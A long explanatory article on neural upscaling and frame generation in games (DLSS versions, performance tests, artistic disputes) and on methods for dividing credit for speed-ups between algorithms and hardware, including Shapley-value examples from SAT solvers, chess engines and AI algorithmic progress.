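A denoiser smooths the grainy picture without tracing more rays. Christoph Schied and colleagues published an influential one in 2017. It first mixes each pixel with the same spot on the same surface in earlier frames, giving the new frame a weight of one fifth. In a still scene, this makes the picture as smooth as nine rays per pixel would. It then averages each pixel with neighbours at a similar distance and angle, so that a wall does not blend into the chair in front of it. Where the brightness varies a lot, it averages more widely, because the variation is probably noise.

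This took about 10 milliseconds at a resolution of 1,920 × 1,080 (1080p) on a graphics card of the time, more than half the time available for a game frame. It can also keep a wall lit for a moment after a lamp goes out, because it reuses old frames, and blur a sharp shadow as if it were noise. Programmers set the rules for such cases by hand and often wrote a separate denoiser for each effect. In 2023 Nvidia released Ray Reconstruction, a neural network that replaces these denoisers and upscales the image in the same step.

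### How upscaling works

Neural upscaling uses the same idea of collecting information from earlier frames. To fill a 4K screen, the computer typically does the following:

1. The game draws the frame at 1080p, which has a quarter of the pixels. In each frame it shifts the points at which it samples the scene by a different fraction of a pixel.
2. The game also supplies a motion vector for each pixel, which is the distance and direction that the surface there has moved on the screen since the last frame. It knows this exactly, because it moved the objects itself.
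3. The computer uses the motion vectors to shift the previous 4K image, so that every surface lines up with its new position.
4. A neural network receives the new small frame, the shifted large one and the distance to each surface. It works out how far to trust the old colours at each point and produces a 4K image.
5. The computer shows this image and keeps it for the next frame.

An ordinary upscaler, such as the one in a television, uses a single picture and fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, so it can't recover detail that the picture missed. By shifting the sample points between frames, a game collects as many real samples in four small frames as in one full 4K frame, as long as nothing changes. A wire thinner than a pixel looks like a row of dashes in one small frame, but the dashes fall in different places in each frame and together they make a line.

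Programs without a network can do this too. AMD's FSR 2, released in 2022, uses shifted samples, motion vectors and hand-written rules. One common rule compares a pixel's old colour with the colours around it in the new frame. If the old colour lies outside their range, the program pulls it into that range, on the assumption that the scene has changed. This removes the ghostly trails that moving objects would leave, but it can also erase the wire when the new frame misses it. A network trained on many examples can more often distinguish a changed scene from a missed detail, so its main advantage over hand-written rules is in deciding which old samples to keep.

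### From one network per game to one for all

Nvidia announced DLSS (Deep Learning Super Sampling) alongside its first RT cores in 2018. At first the company trained a separate network for each game, using reference pictures with 64 samples per pixel. Each network worked mainly from the current frame, so it had to generate missing detail, and the results often looked blurry.

| Version | Year | Main change |
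|---|---|---|
| DLSS 1 | 2018 | A separate upscaling network for each game |
| DLSS 2 | 2020 | One network for all games, using earlier frames |
| DLSS 3 | 2022 | One generated frame for each drawn one |
| DLSS 3.5 | 2023 | A network for denoising |
| DLSS 4 | 2025 | Transformers, and up to three generated frames for each drawn one |
| DLSS 4.5 | 2026 | A larger transformer, and up to five generated frames |
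| DLSS 5 | 2026 | A network that changes lighting and materials |

DLSS 2 could use one network for every game because the network no longer had to learn what a particular game looked like. It only had to combine samples the game had already calculated.

Until 2025, Nvidia's DLSS upscaler used convolutional networks, which combine each pixel with a small window around it in the same way everywhere. A transformer also calculates which other parts of the image matter for each part, so it can use information from farther away. Nvidia says its first DLSS transformer used four times the compute of the network before it, and the one in DLSS 4.5 uses five times the compute of the first. If both figures are right, upscaling a frame now takes about twenty times as much arithmetic as it did before 2025. Nvidia claims that drawing a quarter of the pixels now gives a picture comparable to full 4K, and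 sometimes a better one.

### Generated frames

Frame generation makes extra pictures between two that the game has drawn. The motion vectors describe how objects move, but not how shadows and reflections slide across them. The computer therefore also compares the two finished pictures to find patterns that have shifted, a technique called optical flow. A network then uses both kinds of movement to make the picture in between.

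On the RTX 40 cards of 2022, a special circuit calculated the optical flow, and Nvidia cited this circuit as the reason older cards could not generate frames. A year later, AMD's FSR 3 did the same job with an ordinary program, on cards from several makers. Nvidia then replaced the circuit with a second network that runs on more general circuits. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Doubles DLSS 5 Speed And Slashes VRAM Use* reports that RTX 50 cards use this network, and that a lighter version of it made frame generation up to 35% faster in October 2026.

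DLSS 4.5 can generate five frames for every one that the game draws. Combined with upscaling, this gives the figure that Nvidia uses in its advertising:

$$\frac{1}{4}\ \text{of the pixels} \times \frac{1}{6}\ \text{of the frames} = \frac{1}{24}$$

For every six 4K frames, which contain about 49.8 million pixels, the game draws one 1080p frame of 2.1 million. DLSS estimates the other 23 out of every 24 pixels.

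The game does not run 24 times faster, though, because moving the characters and updating the tree of boxes take as long for a small frame as for a large one, and running the networks also takes time. The fraction also overstates how much the upscaler invents, since it builds many of the estimated pixels from samples that the game calculated a few frames earlier.

### DLSS 5

Every version of DLSS up to 4.5 was meant to approximate the picture that the game would have drawn with more time. Nvidia announced DLSS 5 in March 2026 and released it on 3 September with the basketball game *NBA 2K27*. This version instead takes a finished frame and its motion vectors and adds effects that the game did not calculate, such as light passing through ears and hair, or softer shading on skin.

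HotHardware's *NVIDIA DLSS 5 Launches Thursday With NBA 2K27, Here’s What To Expect* (2026) describes DLSS 5 as a diffusion transformer, the type of network behind many image and video generators. Nvidia developed it from a much larger video model. It can no longer make videos from text, but it is fast enough for games. According to Nvidia, the same input always gives the same output, unlike in most image generators. Developers choose among three versions of the network and set how strongly it affects fine detail and overall colour. They can also exclude parts of the scene.

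Nvidia advertised up to 370 frames a second for the game in 4K on an RTX 5090, and 233 on an RTX 5080. TechSpot's *This Is How DLSS 5 Actually Performs (According to Nvidia)* found in the footnotes that both results used upscaling from a quarter of the pixels and five generated frames for each drawn one. Since one frame in six was drawn, the cards drew about 62 and 39 frames a second. TechSpot adds that they would draw somewhat more with frame generation off, because generating frames takes time.

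Independent tests without generated frames followed within days. In TechSpot's *Testing DLSS 5's Real Performance (No 6X Frame Gen)* (2026), an RTX 5090 ran the game in 4K at 76 frames a second with DLSS 5 on. Without it, the card reached 192, according to УНІАН's *"Проривна" технологія Nvidia DLSS 5 знижує частоту кадрів на 75%*, a Ukrainian news report on tests by the video channel Hardware Unboxed. DLSS 5 thus raised the time per frame from 5.2 to 13.2 milliseconds. The 8-millisecond difference closely matches the 7.9 milliseconds that the channel reported for the network alone. Tom's Hardware's *We tested DLSS 5 in NBA 2K27 with every RTX 50-series GPU* reports 90 frames a second, 22% more than the standard card, from an unusually powerful RTX 5090 that drew nearly 850 watts. The standard card therefore ran at about 74, close to TechSpot's result.

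The network always processes the full 4K image, so it takes almost the same time, 7.9 milliseconds, at any graphics settings. TechSpot gained only 9 frames a second by switching from the highest settings to the lowest. Upscaling from a smaller frame also adds little speed, for the same reason. On the cheaper RTX 5060 Ti, the network takes 31 milliseconds in 4K, which would limit the game to 32 drawn frames a second even if everything else took no time.

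### Five times faster on the same chip

In March, Nvidia demonstrated DLSS 5 on two RTX 5090 cards. By September it needed only one, and Nvidia said the software had become five times faster in six months. Nobody outside the company has checked this number, but no new chip was involved. If the gain applies to the network's running time in 4K, the March version would have needed about 40 milliseconds per frame on a single card.

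Edward Liu, who directs applied deep-learning research at Nvidia, said the September network was smaller than the one in the demonstration, according to TweakTown's *DLSS 5's performance has improved by a factor of 5X*. Nvidia also credited better kernels, the small programs that run a network's calculations on the chip. In the identity for running time, a smaller network reduces the operations needed, and better kernels raise the share of peak. Nvidia has not said how much each contributed. The two versions also did not do quite the same task, since TechSpot found that Nvidia had "seriously toned down" the effect since March.

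Nvidia doubled the speed again in October with a network of roughly 118 million parameters, 24% fewer than before. If the arithmetic had also fallen by 24%, the network would be only 1.3 times faster. The remaining factor of 1.5 could come from better kernels or from a design that uses each parameter less often. An image network applies the same parameters at many points in the picture, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to the number of operations.

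TechSpot's *DLSS 5 Just Got a Lot Faster, but Is It Worth Using?* tested the new network and found it nearly twice as fast across the RTX 50 cards, with little change in image quality. The whole game speeds up less, as Amdahl's law predicts. On the RTX 5090, the old network took 60% of each frame's time, so doubling its speed makes the game 1/(0.4 + 0.3), or about 1.4, times as fast. Nvidia claims the same speedup for *NBA 2K27*.

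### Is it the same answer?

By the strict definition, neural upscaling is an approximation rather than an algorithmic improvement, because an upscaled frame differs from the 4K frame the game would render without upscaling.

But the ordinary 4K frame is an approximation too. A pixel covers a small area of the scene, and its correct colour is the average over that area, but a game usually samples only one point in it. Nvidia has used 16K reference pictures for training, which have 16 times as many pixels as 4K. An upscaled frame can be closer to such a reference than the ordinary frame because it combines samples from many frames.

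A fairer test would therefore fix the distance from the reference and compare the operations needed to reach it, as Bitterli and colleagues did for ReSTIR. Upscaling would do well in most of a typical picture, but worse where a character steps aside and uncovers a wall, because the network has to estimate that wall without earlier samples. An average over the whole picture hides such places. A flickering wire can also annoy viewers more than a whole wall in a slightly wrong shade. The size of the improvement therefore depends on how someone measures the error, a problem that doesn't arise when comparing algorithms for sorting a list of names.

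Generated frames also have a reference, which is the frame the game could have drawn at that moment. They serve the same purpose as drawn frames for someone watching a recording, with some errors, but they are less useful to a player because they don't respond to anything the player has done since the last drawn frame. Counting generated and drawn frames equally therefore compares two different tasks.

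DonanımHaber's *DLSS 5 nedir?*, a Turkish article, points out that nobody can measure how correct DLSS 5's output is, because no single correct image exists. Nvidia's own argument for the product supports this. The company says that even with unlimited rays a game would not look like a film, because developers have already simplified the hair and skin in the scene. The network adds something that the game's data do not contain, so ordinary rendering could never produce the same picture. HotHardware's *NVIDIA DLSS 5 Neural Rendering Tested* calls it a post-processing filter and doubts that "rendering" is the right word. On this view DLSS 5 solves a new problem, and comparing its speed with that of ordinary rendering means little. Comparing the speed of one version with the next is still useful if people judge the pictures equally good.

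### How much depends on tensor cores

Any processor can run a neural network, but upscaling speeds up a game only if the network runs quickly. Suppose a 4K frame takes 20 milliseconds to draw in full, and 16 of those depend on the number of pixels. Drawing a quarter of the pixels cuts the time to 8 milliseconds. An upscaler that takes 2 milliseconds brings the total to 10, so the game runs twice as fast, but one that takes 12 brings it back to 20.

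An RTX 5090's tensor cores can do about eight times as much arithmetic per second with 8-bit numbers as its general units can with 16-bit or 32-bit ones. If the general units reached the same share of their peak speed, the 2-millisecond network in the example would take 16 milliseconds on them, and upscaling would be slower than drawing every pixel. The first network for DLSS 5 would take about 63 milliseconds instead of 7.9.

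Ordinary programs avoid the problem by doing less arithmetic. FSR 2 needs no special circuits and takes a millisecond or two per 4K frame on a fast card, so it speeds up a game about as much as DLSS does at the same starting resolution. Nvidia did something similar in 2019 with a version of DLSS for the game *Control* that ran on the general units. Most of the speed-up therefore comes from drawing fewer pixels and reusing old ones, which doesn't require tensor cores. Tensor cores make a better picture possible, which lets players start from a lower resolution before the errors bother them.

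Intel's XeSS, released in 2022, shows the same trade-off within a single product. On Intel's own cards, it runs a network on circuits built for matrix multiplication. On other makers' cards, it runs a smaller network using an instruction, found on most recent GPUs, that multiplies four pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds the results. The smaller network gave a smaller speedup, and reviewers generally found its images less sharp and stable.

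AMD moved to a neural network with FSR 4 in 2025, and at first offered it only on its newest cards, whose circuits handle 8-bit arithmetic much faster. That summer the company published source code that included a version for 8-bit whole numbers, apparently by mistake, and users soon had it running on older cards. It took longer per frame on those cards, but was often still faster than drawing the full image. Nvidia likewise released DLSS 5 only for RTX 50 cards, and modders then got it working on the RTX 40, 30 and 20 series, all of which have tensor cores. After that, Nvidia said it planned to support the RTX 40 series officially. Which cards a company supports therefore depends on what it chooses to sell and maintain, as well as on what the chips can do.

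Newer networks depend more on the special circuits. The network in DLSS 4.5 uses an 8-bit number format that the tensor cores of the RTX 20 and 30 series do not support directly, and it slows those cards noticeably more than newer ones. A network with twenty times the arithmetic would have been far too slow for a game in 2018. Nvidia's researchers used the faster hardware to make a better picture in about the same time.

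### Delay, errors and artistic intent

Critics of frame generation object first to the delay. The computer has to finish the second of two drawn frames before it can generate the pictures between them, then hold that frame back while it shows them. With five generated frames, the wait is five sixths of the time between drawn frames, or about 21 milliseconds at 39 drawn frames a second and about 13 at 62, plus the time it takes to generate the pictures. The game may look as if it runs at 233 frames a second, but it responds to the player a little more slowly than an ordinary game at 39.

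Nvidia offsets some of this delay with Reflex, which stops frames from queuing up before the graphics card can draw them. But a player who uses Reflex without frame generation gets a faster response still. Reviewers mostly recommend generated frames only when a game already runs well. Tom's Hardware leaves them out of its tests for that reason, and found the RTX 5080's delay with DLSS 5 in 4K already close to the limit of what it considers acceptable. A program could avoid the wait by predicting the frame after the latest one, but it would have to guess what the player and the other characters will do next.

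Errors are most visible where things move or appear suddenly. Ghostly trails behind moving objects have become rarer with each version of DLSS, but generated frames have often had trouble with text that stays fixed on the screen while the scene moves behind it. In GamesRadar's *Hands-on with DLSS 5 in NBA 2K27*, a reviewer who opposes using generative AI on game art admitted that DLSS 5 made the court and the crowd look impressively real, but during interviews the lip movements did not suit the more lifelike faces.

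The sharpest dispute is over who decides what a game looks like. When Nvidia showed DLSS 5 in March, it gave two characters from *Resident Evil Requiem* smooth, glossy faces, and many players compared the effect to a beauty filter. According to Engadget's *Why is the internet so upset about NVIDIA's DLSS 5?*, the artist Karla Ortiz called it disrespectful to developers' art direction, and other critics feared that games would look alike if they all used the same network. Capcom, the game's developer, reportedly did not know that the demonstration would include its game.

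Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, replied that the critics were "completely wrong", because DLSS 5 works at the level of the scene's geometry and developers control it. The claim about geometry is weak, since Nvidia itself describes the network as working from the finished frame and its motion vectors, although it can use other data from the game. The claim about developer control has held up better. The studio behind *NBA 2K27* used the controls to limit changes to the players' faces, and the reviewer at Tom's Hardware thought the result looked more correct than the game without DLSS 5.

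Developer control does not guarantee that players will find the result worthwhile. DLSS 5 came to *Hogwarts Legacy* in November 2026 with a much milder effect than in the early demonstrations. Foley reports in *Nvidia DLSS 5 AI in Hogwarts Legacy* that some players then complained that they could hardly see the effect and that it still lowered their frame rates and used more electricity.

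## How to divide the credit for a speed-up

Neural upscaling combines a new method with new circuits, and timing the finished product can't show how much each contributed. A two-by-two comparison can. It runs the old method and the new one on both the old chip and the new chip, which gives four running times. These times are invented to show how it works:

| | Old chip | New chip |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 100 seconds | 50 seconds |
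| New method | 20 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

On the old chip, the new method is 5 times faster than the old one. The new chip runs the old method 2 times faster. If these gains were independent they would multiply to 10, and the new method would take 10 seconds on the new chip. It takes 2.5 seconds, 40 times less than the original 100. The extra factor of 4 is the interaction:

$$\text{interaction} = \frac{\text{joint gain}}{\text{gain from algorithm alone} \times \text{gain from hardware alone}} = \frac{40}{5 \times 2} = 4$$

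An interaction above 1 means that each improvement gives a larger speed-up when the other is present, as when a method consists of matrix multiplications and the new chip has tensor cores. The interaction can be below 1 if, for example, a program spends most of its time waiting for memory. A method that reads less data and a chip with faster memory both shorten the same wait, so their combined speed-up is less than the product of their separate speed-ups.

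### Who gets the interaction?

The credit each improvement gets depends on which comes first. If the programmer changes the method first, the time falls from 100 seconds to 20, and the new chip then cuts it to 2.5. If the new chip comes first, the time falls from 100 seconds to 50, and the new method then cuts it to 2.5.

| Order | Algorithm's gain | Hardware's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm first | 5 times | 8 times |
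| Hardware first | 20 times | 2 times |
| Average of both orders | 10 times | 4 times |

The factors in every row multiply to 40, so a person can truthfully credit algorithms with a factor of 20 or chips with a factor of 8, depending on which they want to praise.

The last row uses a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings. Each player gets the average of what the team gains when that player joins, taken over every order in which the players could join. Because speed-ups multiply, the average here is on a logarithmic scale. This credits the algorithm with a speed-up of √(5 × 20) = 10 and the hardware with √(8 × 2) = 4, which splits the interaction between them equally. On that scale, the algorithm has 62% of the credit.

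The algorithm's share of the credit depends on the scale. With the same four times, averaging the seconds saved would give it 65%, and averaging the gain in runs completed per hour would give it 54%. The logarithmic scale gives the same answer for time and for speed, but the equal split is still a convention. A person who already owns the new chip will gain a factor of 20 from the new method, whatever Shapley's average is, so a study should publish all four times.

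Wald and colleagues used rays and RT cores to search for points in ocean data, a real example with a large interaction of about 7. Shapley's method credits the ray program with a factor of 1.1 and the new card with 2.2, although neither gave a speed-up alone.

### Old and new solvers for logical formulas

A SAT solver takes a formula made of true-or-false variables and looks for values that make the whole formula true, or proves that none exist. Engineers use such solvers to check chip designs, for example. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving*, by Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider, compares three solvers from 1996 to 2003 running on a 2019 computer with three solvers from 2016 to 2019 running on a 1999 Pentium III. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems.

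| Problems solved out of 200 | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers, average of three | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers, average of three | 94 | 191 |
| Solved by at least one old solver | 87 | 124 |
| Solved by at least one new solver | 124 | 198 |

The new solvers on the old computer won narrowly, solving 94 problems to the other team's 80. If a problem counts as solved when any member of a team finished it, the teams tie at 124.

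The contest itself uses only two of the four combinations of old or new solvers with the old or new computer. Between the combination where both are old and the one where both are new, the number of problems that at least one solver finished rises from 87 to 198, a gain of 111. New solvers alone add 37, the new computer alone adds 37, and the other 37 need both. Because counts add instead of multiplying, Shapley's method can use an ordinary average, which splits the credit evenly. With the average number of problems finished per solver, about half of the gain needs both, and the algorithms get 55% of the credit. These counts probably understate the interaction, because the new solvers on the new computer had almost no problems left to solve.

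The gain from better hardware varied far more between solvers than the averages suggest. With twenty years of hardware improvements, Grasp, the oldest solver, went from solving 73 problems to 76, while siege, from 2003, went from 37 to 93. A comparison that used only Grasp would suggest that better hardware barely helped.

Differences in programming skill could also distort the result, so Fichte and colleagues included solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style. One uses the method of the early 1990s, which guesses a value for a variable, follows the consequences and backs up when it meets a contradiction. A newer one also works out which guesses caused the contradiction and adds a rule against repeating them. The older method solved 6 problems on the old computer and 4 on the new one, while the newer method solved 31 on the old computer and 98 on the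 new one. The faster computer therefore helped only the newer method in this test, although simplifying the formulas beforehand raised the older method's total on the new computer to 45.

The experiment leaves out parallel solvers because the old computer lacked the hardware to run them. As a result, the experiment gives no credit to the new computer's extra processor cores. All the solvers ran on modern operating systems, and most were compiled with modern compilers, so the old solvers may have performed better on the old computer than they did in 1999.

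### Chess engines

Chess programs, called engines, have a long history and a common measure of strength, the Elo rating. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% of the available points, and one rated 400 points above should score about 91%.

Albert Silver heard two strong chess players say that engines had improved over the past decade only because computers were faster. In reply, he set up a match, which he describes in *Komodo 8* (Silver, 2014). The new Komodo 8 ran on a smartphone, and Deep Shredder 10, a top engine of 2006, ran on a desktop computer that he measured as about 50 times faster. Komodo won four games and drew two.

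The match had only six games, and Silver wrote for ChessBase, which sold Komodo. He measured the factor of 50 by running Komodo on both machines, so it doesn't show how much Shredder gained from the desktop. One reader doubted that software from 2006 could use a 2014 processor efficiently. The match makes it likely that software improvements outweighed the desktop's speed advantage, but it doesn't show by how much.

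In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a fuller test to separate three sources of progress: better software, bigger computers, and software better suited to bigger computers. The test has two matches. In the first, the old engine plays on its own hardware, and testers find how little compute the new engine needs to equal it. In the second, the new engine plays on its own hardware, and testers find how much compute the old engine needs to catch up. If the new engine could equal the old one with a hundredth of the old compute, but the old engine needed 10,000 times the new compute to catch up, much of the progress would be adaptation to bigger computers.

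*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021), a post on the forum LessWrong, compared versions 3 and 13 of Stockfish, a leading chess engine. The versions are eight years apart, and a good home processor became about 8 times faster in that period. Giving the old version 8 times more compute closed 189 points of a 379-point gap, so hardware gets half the credit. But when Stockfish's developers played their own versions against each other, the gap was 631 points, which lowers hardware's share to 30%. The old version needed 32 times more compute to match the new one. Measured in doublings of compute, software contributed five and hardware three, so software's share is 63%.

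Over a longer period, hardware accounted for a smaller share of the improvement. hippke played Rebel 6, a chess engine from the 1990s, against Stockfish 13 on the same modern computer. Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and lost the rest, which put it about 941 Elo points behind.

| | 90-megahertz Pentium | Modern computer |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2,415 | 2,689 |
| Stockfish 13 | not measured | 3,630 |

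Rebel gained 274 points from about 200 times more compute, which is 23% of the total gain of 1,215 points. This calculation counts the gain from hardware first, so the 77% left for the algorithm includes the interaction between hardware and algorithm.

Another of hippke's tests gives a rough estimate of the missing rating, that of Stockfish on the Pentium. Stockfish 13 played as well as Rebel did on modern hardware while examining only 20,000 positions per move, against Rebel's 16 million. The Pentium let Rebel examine 90,000, so Stockfish should have reached at least 2,689 on it, even if it took four times as long over each position. Counting the algorithm first would then credit it with at least 274 points and the hardware with at most 941. Averaging the two orders gives the algorithm at least half of the credit. This assumes that the old computer had 128 megabytes of memory, much more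 than was common at the time.

The share of credit changes with the period because extra compute helps an engine less as it gets stronger. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a companion post, hippke repeatedly halved the compute of Stockfish 8. The first halving, from 17.5 million positions per move, lowered its rating by 14 points, and the last, from about 8,500, lowered it by 335. hippke therefore argued that no fixed percentage can be right.

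Rating records are harder to interpret than matches. In 2008 the Swedish Chess Computer Association moved its tests to a computer with twice the clock speed and four times as many cores, just as a much stronger program, Rybka 3, took the lead. The top rating on its list jumped, and the jump alone doesn't show how much each change contributed. Grace separated the two effects by comparing this jump with the smaller one on two other rating lists, which had not changed computers at that time. The difference was about 120 points, the same as the average program gained from the new computer. She found that the evidence from four decades of chess was very noisy but consistent with hardware causing about half of the progress.

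*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), by Neil Thompson and co-authors, gives a higher estimate, with computing power explaining 49 to 94% of the improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. Computing power's share in a statistical estimate like this can include gains from better methods that appeared in the same years. A two-by-two comparison avoids this error.

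### Go and factoring

The split is less clear for the board game Go. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress*, which summarises Grace's survey, reports that programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades. (A stone is an extra piece that a weaker player gets at the start to even the game.) Doubling a program's compute added roughly 100 Elo points, and less at high levels. This suggests that hardware accounted for about half of the progress. But many programs played on a public server from whatever computers their developers chose, often better ones for important tournaments. Nobody reran the old programs on new machines. AI Impacts has low confidence in its overall estimate and hasn't updated these findings since 2013.

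Neural networks have since made the credit harder to divide. A commenter on Christiano's post points out that KataGo, an open-source Go program, plays at a strong amateur level on one processor core even when it barely searches ahead. Old programs can't match that on large clusters. If we timed only the game, we would credit the algorithm with nearly all of the improvement. But the commenter credits new hardware, because training the network would have been implausible on the hardware of twenty years earlier. The four running times don't include the compute used for training.

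Factoring means finding the prime numbers that multiply to a given number, and the security of RSA, a common encryption method, depends on how hard this is for large numbers. The largest number factored grew from about 20 digits in the 1970s to more than 220 by 2013. However, Grace found that the computation used to set a record had risen about ten-thousandfold since 1990. Teams had bought or borrowed more computers, run them for longer, and used faster machines and better methods, and the published records don't show how much each change contributed.

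One later comparison holds the hardware roughly fixed. Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm*, factored a 240-digit number and also set a record for the discrete logarithm, a related problem of finding the exponent that produced a given remainder. Both computations spend most of their time searching for pairs of numbers that break into small primes. For the discrete logarithm, this search took 25% less time than in the previous record on similar hardware, although the new problem was larger (795 bits instead of 768). By the standard formula for the method's running time, which is very rough, it should have taken a little over twice as long. Better choices of settings and some known but little-used techniques had therefore made the search about three times faster. This comparison doesn't show how much hardware contributed.

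### What can go wrong

People who want to show progress can choose problems that show it. Grace reports that the performance of SAT solvers in the regular competitions improved by 5 to 15% a year. She contrasts this with problems that João Marques-Silva, a researcher in the field, collected to illustrate how far solvers had come. One of these problems took more than 3,000 seconds in 1994, 12 seconds in 1996 and a hundredth of a second in 2001.

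A weak baseline has the same effect. If the old method were plain Python loops like Chen's, that choice alone would give the new method most of the credit.

Developers also tune programs for the machines they own. MapleSat19, which won a 2019 competition, solved 29 fewer problems than Glucose on the 1999 computer but 7 more on the 2019 one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that tuning for modern hardware was partly responsible. A contributor to the forum thread *Computer Chess Progress* suggests that an old processor may slow a modern engine more than an old one, and that some of the modern engine's search techniques may even do harm when it can examine few positions. Old programs can also be poorly suited to new computers. Some of the old SAT solvers crashed or solved fewer problems in 64-bit form, so Fichte and colleagues ran them in 32-bit form. Versions rewritten for the new computer might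 have done better.

The result can also depend on the size of the problem. Merge sort's advantage grows with the length of the list, so testing only a very long list gives it credit for a task that few people faced when computers were slow. Fichte and colleagues rejected a set of SAT problems from the early 1990s because a modern solver finished almost all of them in under a second, and rejected the largest recent ones because they would not run on the old computer. They used problems from competitions held around 2009 to 2012. Christiano makes this dependence explicit by using two matches to measure progress at both the old level of play and the new one.

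Finally, the four runs have to produce equally good answers. In ray tracing, allowing an error of 10% instead of 5% cuts the number of rays needed to a quarter, so a comparison that ignored the error would show a fourfold speed-up with no change of method or chip. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) avoids this by counting a method as twice as good if it reaches the same benchmark score with half the compute.

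### When one of the four times does not exist

Ray-tracing cores break the comparison in a more basic way. If the old method is testing every triangle and the new one is the bounding volume hierarchy, with the GTX 1080 Ti as the old chip and the RTX 2080 Ti as the new one, then one of the four measurements should be the time an RT core takes without a hierarchy. But an RT core needs a hierarchy to work. The 18 seconds per frame given earlier for this case is a calculation that assumes the core could test loose triangles at full speed.

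The credit therefore depends on what someone writes in the empty place. For the scene of 1.1 million triangles, Shapley's method gives:

| Entry for the old method on the new chip | Credit to the tree | Credit to the new card |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined RT core that tests loose triangles | 22,000 times | 9 times |
| General units of the new card test every triangle | about 60,000 times | 3.4 times |
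| Nothing, because the core cannot do it | undefined | undefined |

The credit can also be divided by historical order. The tree came first, so it can be credited with the 22,000-fold speed-up it brought on ordinary processors, and the new card with the further factor of 9. Both factors measure changes that people could actually make, but this method credits the whole interaction to the card.

Upscaling doesn't have this problem, because a card with tensor cores can still draw every pixel. In the invented example from the previous section, drawing the full frame takes 20 milliseconds with or without tensor cores. Upscaling takes 24 milliseconds without them and 10 with them. Tensor cores alone don't change the game's speed and upscaling alone makes it slower, but together they double it. Shapley's method assigns a factor of 1.3 to upscaling and 1.55 to the tensor cores.

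Full two-by-two comparisons exist mainly for programs that can run on old machines, so they leave out the programs that depend most on new ones. For the SAT contest, Fichte and colleagues chose a Pentium III computer from 1999 because the older Pentium II could not use the gigabyte of memory that modern systems and solvers need. A language model with tens of billions of parameters could not have been loaded onto that computer. A contributor to *The future of computer chess*, another forum thread, estimates that Stockfish 17.1 would still play above 3,000 Elo on a 386, a 1980s processor. On the earlier 286, its neural network would not fit into memory.

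## How algorithmic progress in AI is measured

Nobody can train a large modern language model on a computer from 2012, so AI researchers usually leave the chips out of the comparison. They count the floating-point operations (FLOP) that training takes, which don't depend on the machine, and calculate how many fewer a better method needs to train an equally good model.

### Compute-equivalent gain

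A new method's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to train a model to a certain standard. If an old method needs 100 units of compute and the new one needs 25, the gain is 4. Forecasters say that a developer who uses 100 units with the new method has 400 units of "effective compute", because the old method would have needed 400 to do as well.

That last step assumes that the gain stays the same in larger training runs, which is often false. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore define the gain as a function *f*(*C*) of the compute *C* that the old method uses:

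$$\text{performance of new method with } \frac{C}{f(C)} = \text{performance of old method with } C$$

Suppose that *f*(100) = 4 and *f*(10,000) = 10. The new method then needs 25 units of compute to match the old one at 100 units, and 1,000 units to match it at 10,000. Researchers call this a scale-dependent improvement. Its advantage grows with compute, much as the advantage of merge sort grows with the length of the list.

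The calculation also needs a measure of performance. For language models, this is often the loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. A loss of 5.3 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 200 equally likely tokens, because *e* to the power of 5.3 is about 200.

### Two early estimates

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI made the first well-known estimate in 2020, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They took AlexNet's 2012 accuracy on a standard collection of photographs and looked for later networks that matched it with the least compute. By 2019 the compute needed had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months. Moore's law would have given a factor of about 11 over the same seven years.

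*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used published results from hundreds of language models rather than a single performance target. It estimates, using a statistical model, that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold each year, and 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The estimate covers only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

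The statistical model assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, which is untrue. If the developers with the most compute also tend to have the best methods, the effect of one can be mistaken for the effect of the other. Parker Whitfill, who raised this objection, found that the true rate of growth could be as much as nine times slower than estimated. One of the researchers behind the 2024 estimate calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's newsletter article *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

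### Taking the improvements out again

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They built a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced its modern components with older ones, one at a time. For each version, they measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Modern component | What it replaced | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer's main calculation | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
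| An optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters) that sets a separate step size for each parameter | One step size for all parameters | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position in the text | An older encoding based on fixed waves | 1.44 |
| A newer function between the matrix multiplications | An older function | 1.17 |
| A newer schedule for shrinking the steps during training | Older schedules | less than 1.05 |

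Most of these gains are small, and their combined effect is less than their product. Gundlach and colleagues put four older components into the transformer at once. Multiplying the gains measured separately gave 3.55 for the modern version, but its measured gain was only 1.33. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the type of network that most language models used before 2017. The product of the separate gains was 21.7, and the measured gain was 7.9.

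In the two-by-two comparison, the interaction is well below 1. Gundlach and colleagues explain this with the example of putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car would run worse than the Model T did because its other parts were not made for that engine, so the test would exaggerate how much engines had improved.

For improvements they could not test, they used factors from other papers: about 2 for mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parameters for each token, about 3 for better training text, and about 1.6 for better ways of cutting text into tokens. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives 76, about 1/290 of 22,000.

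### Two changes that helped more at larger scale

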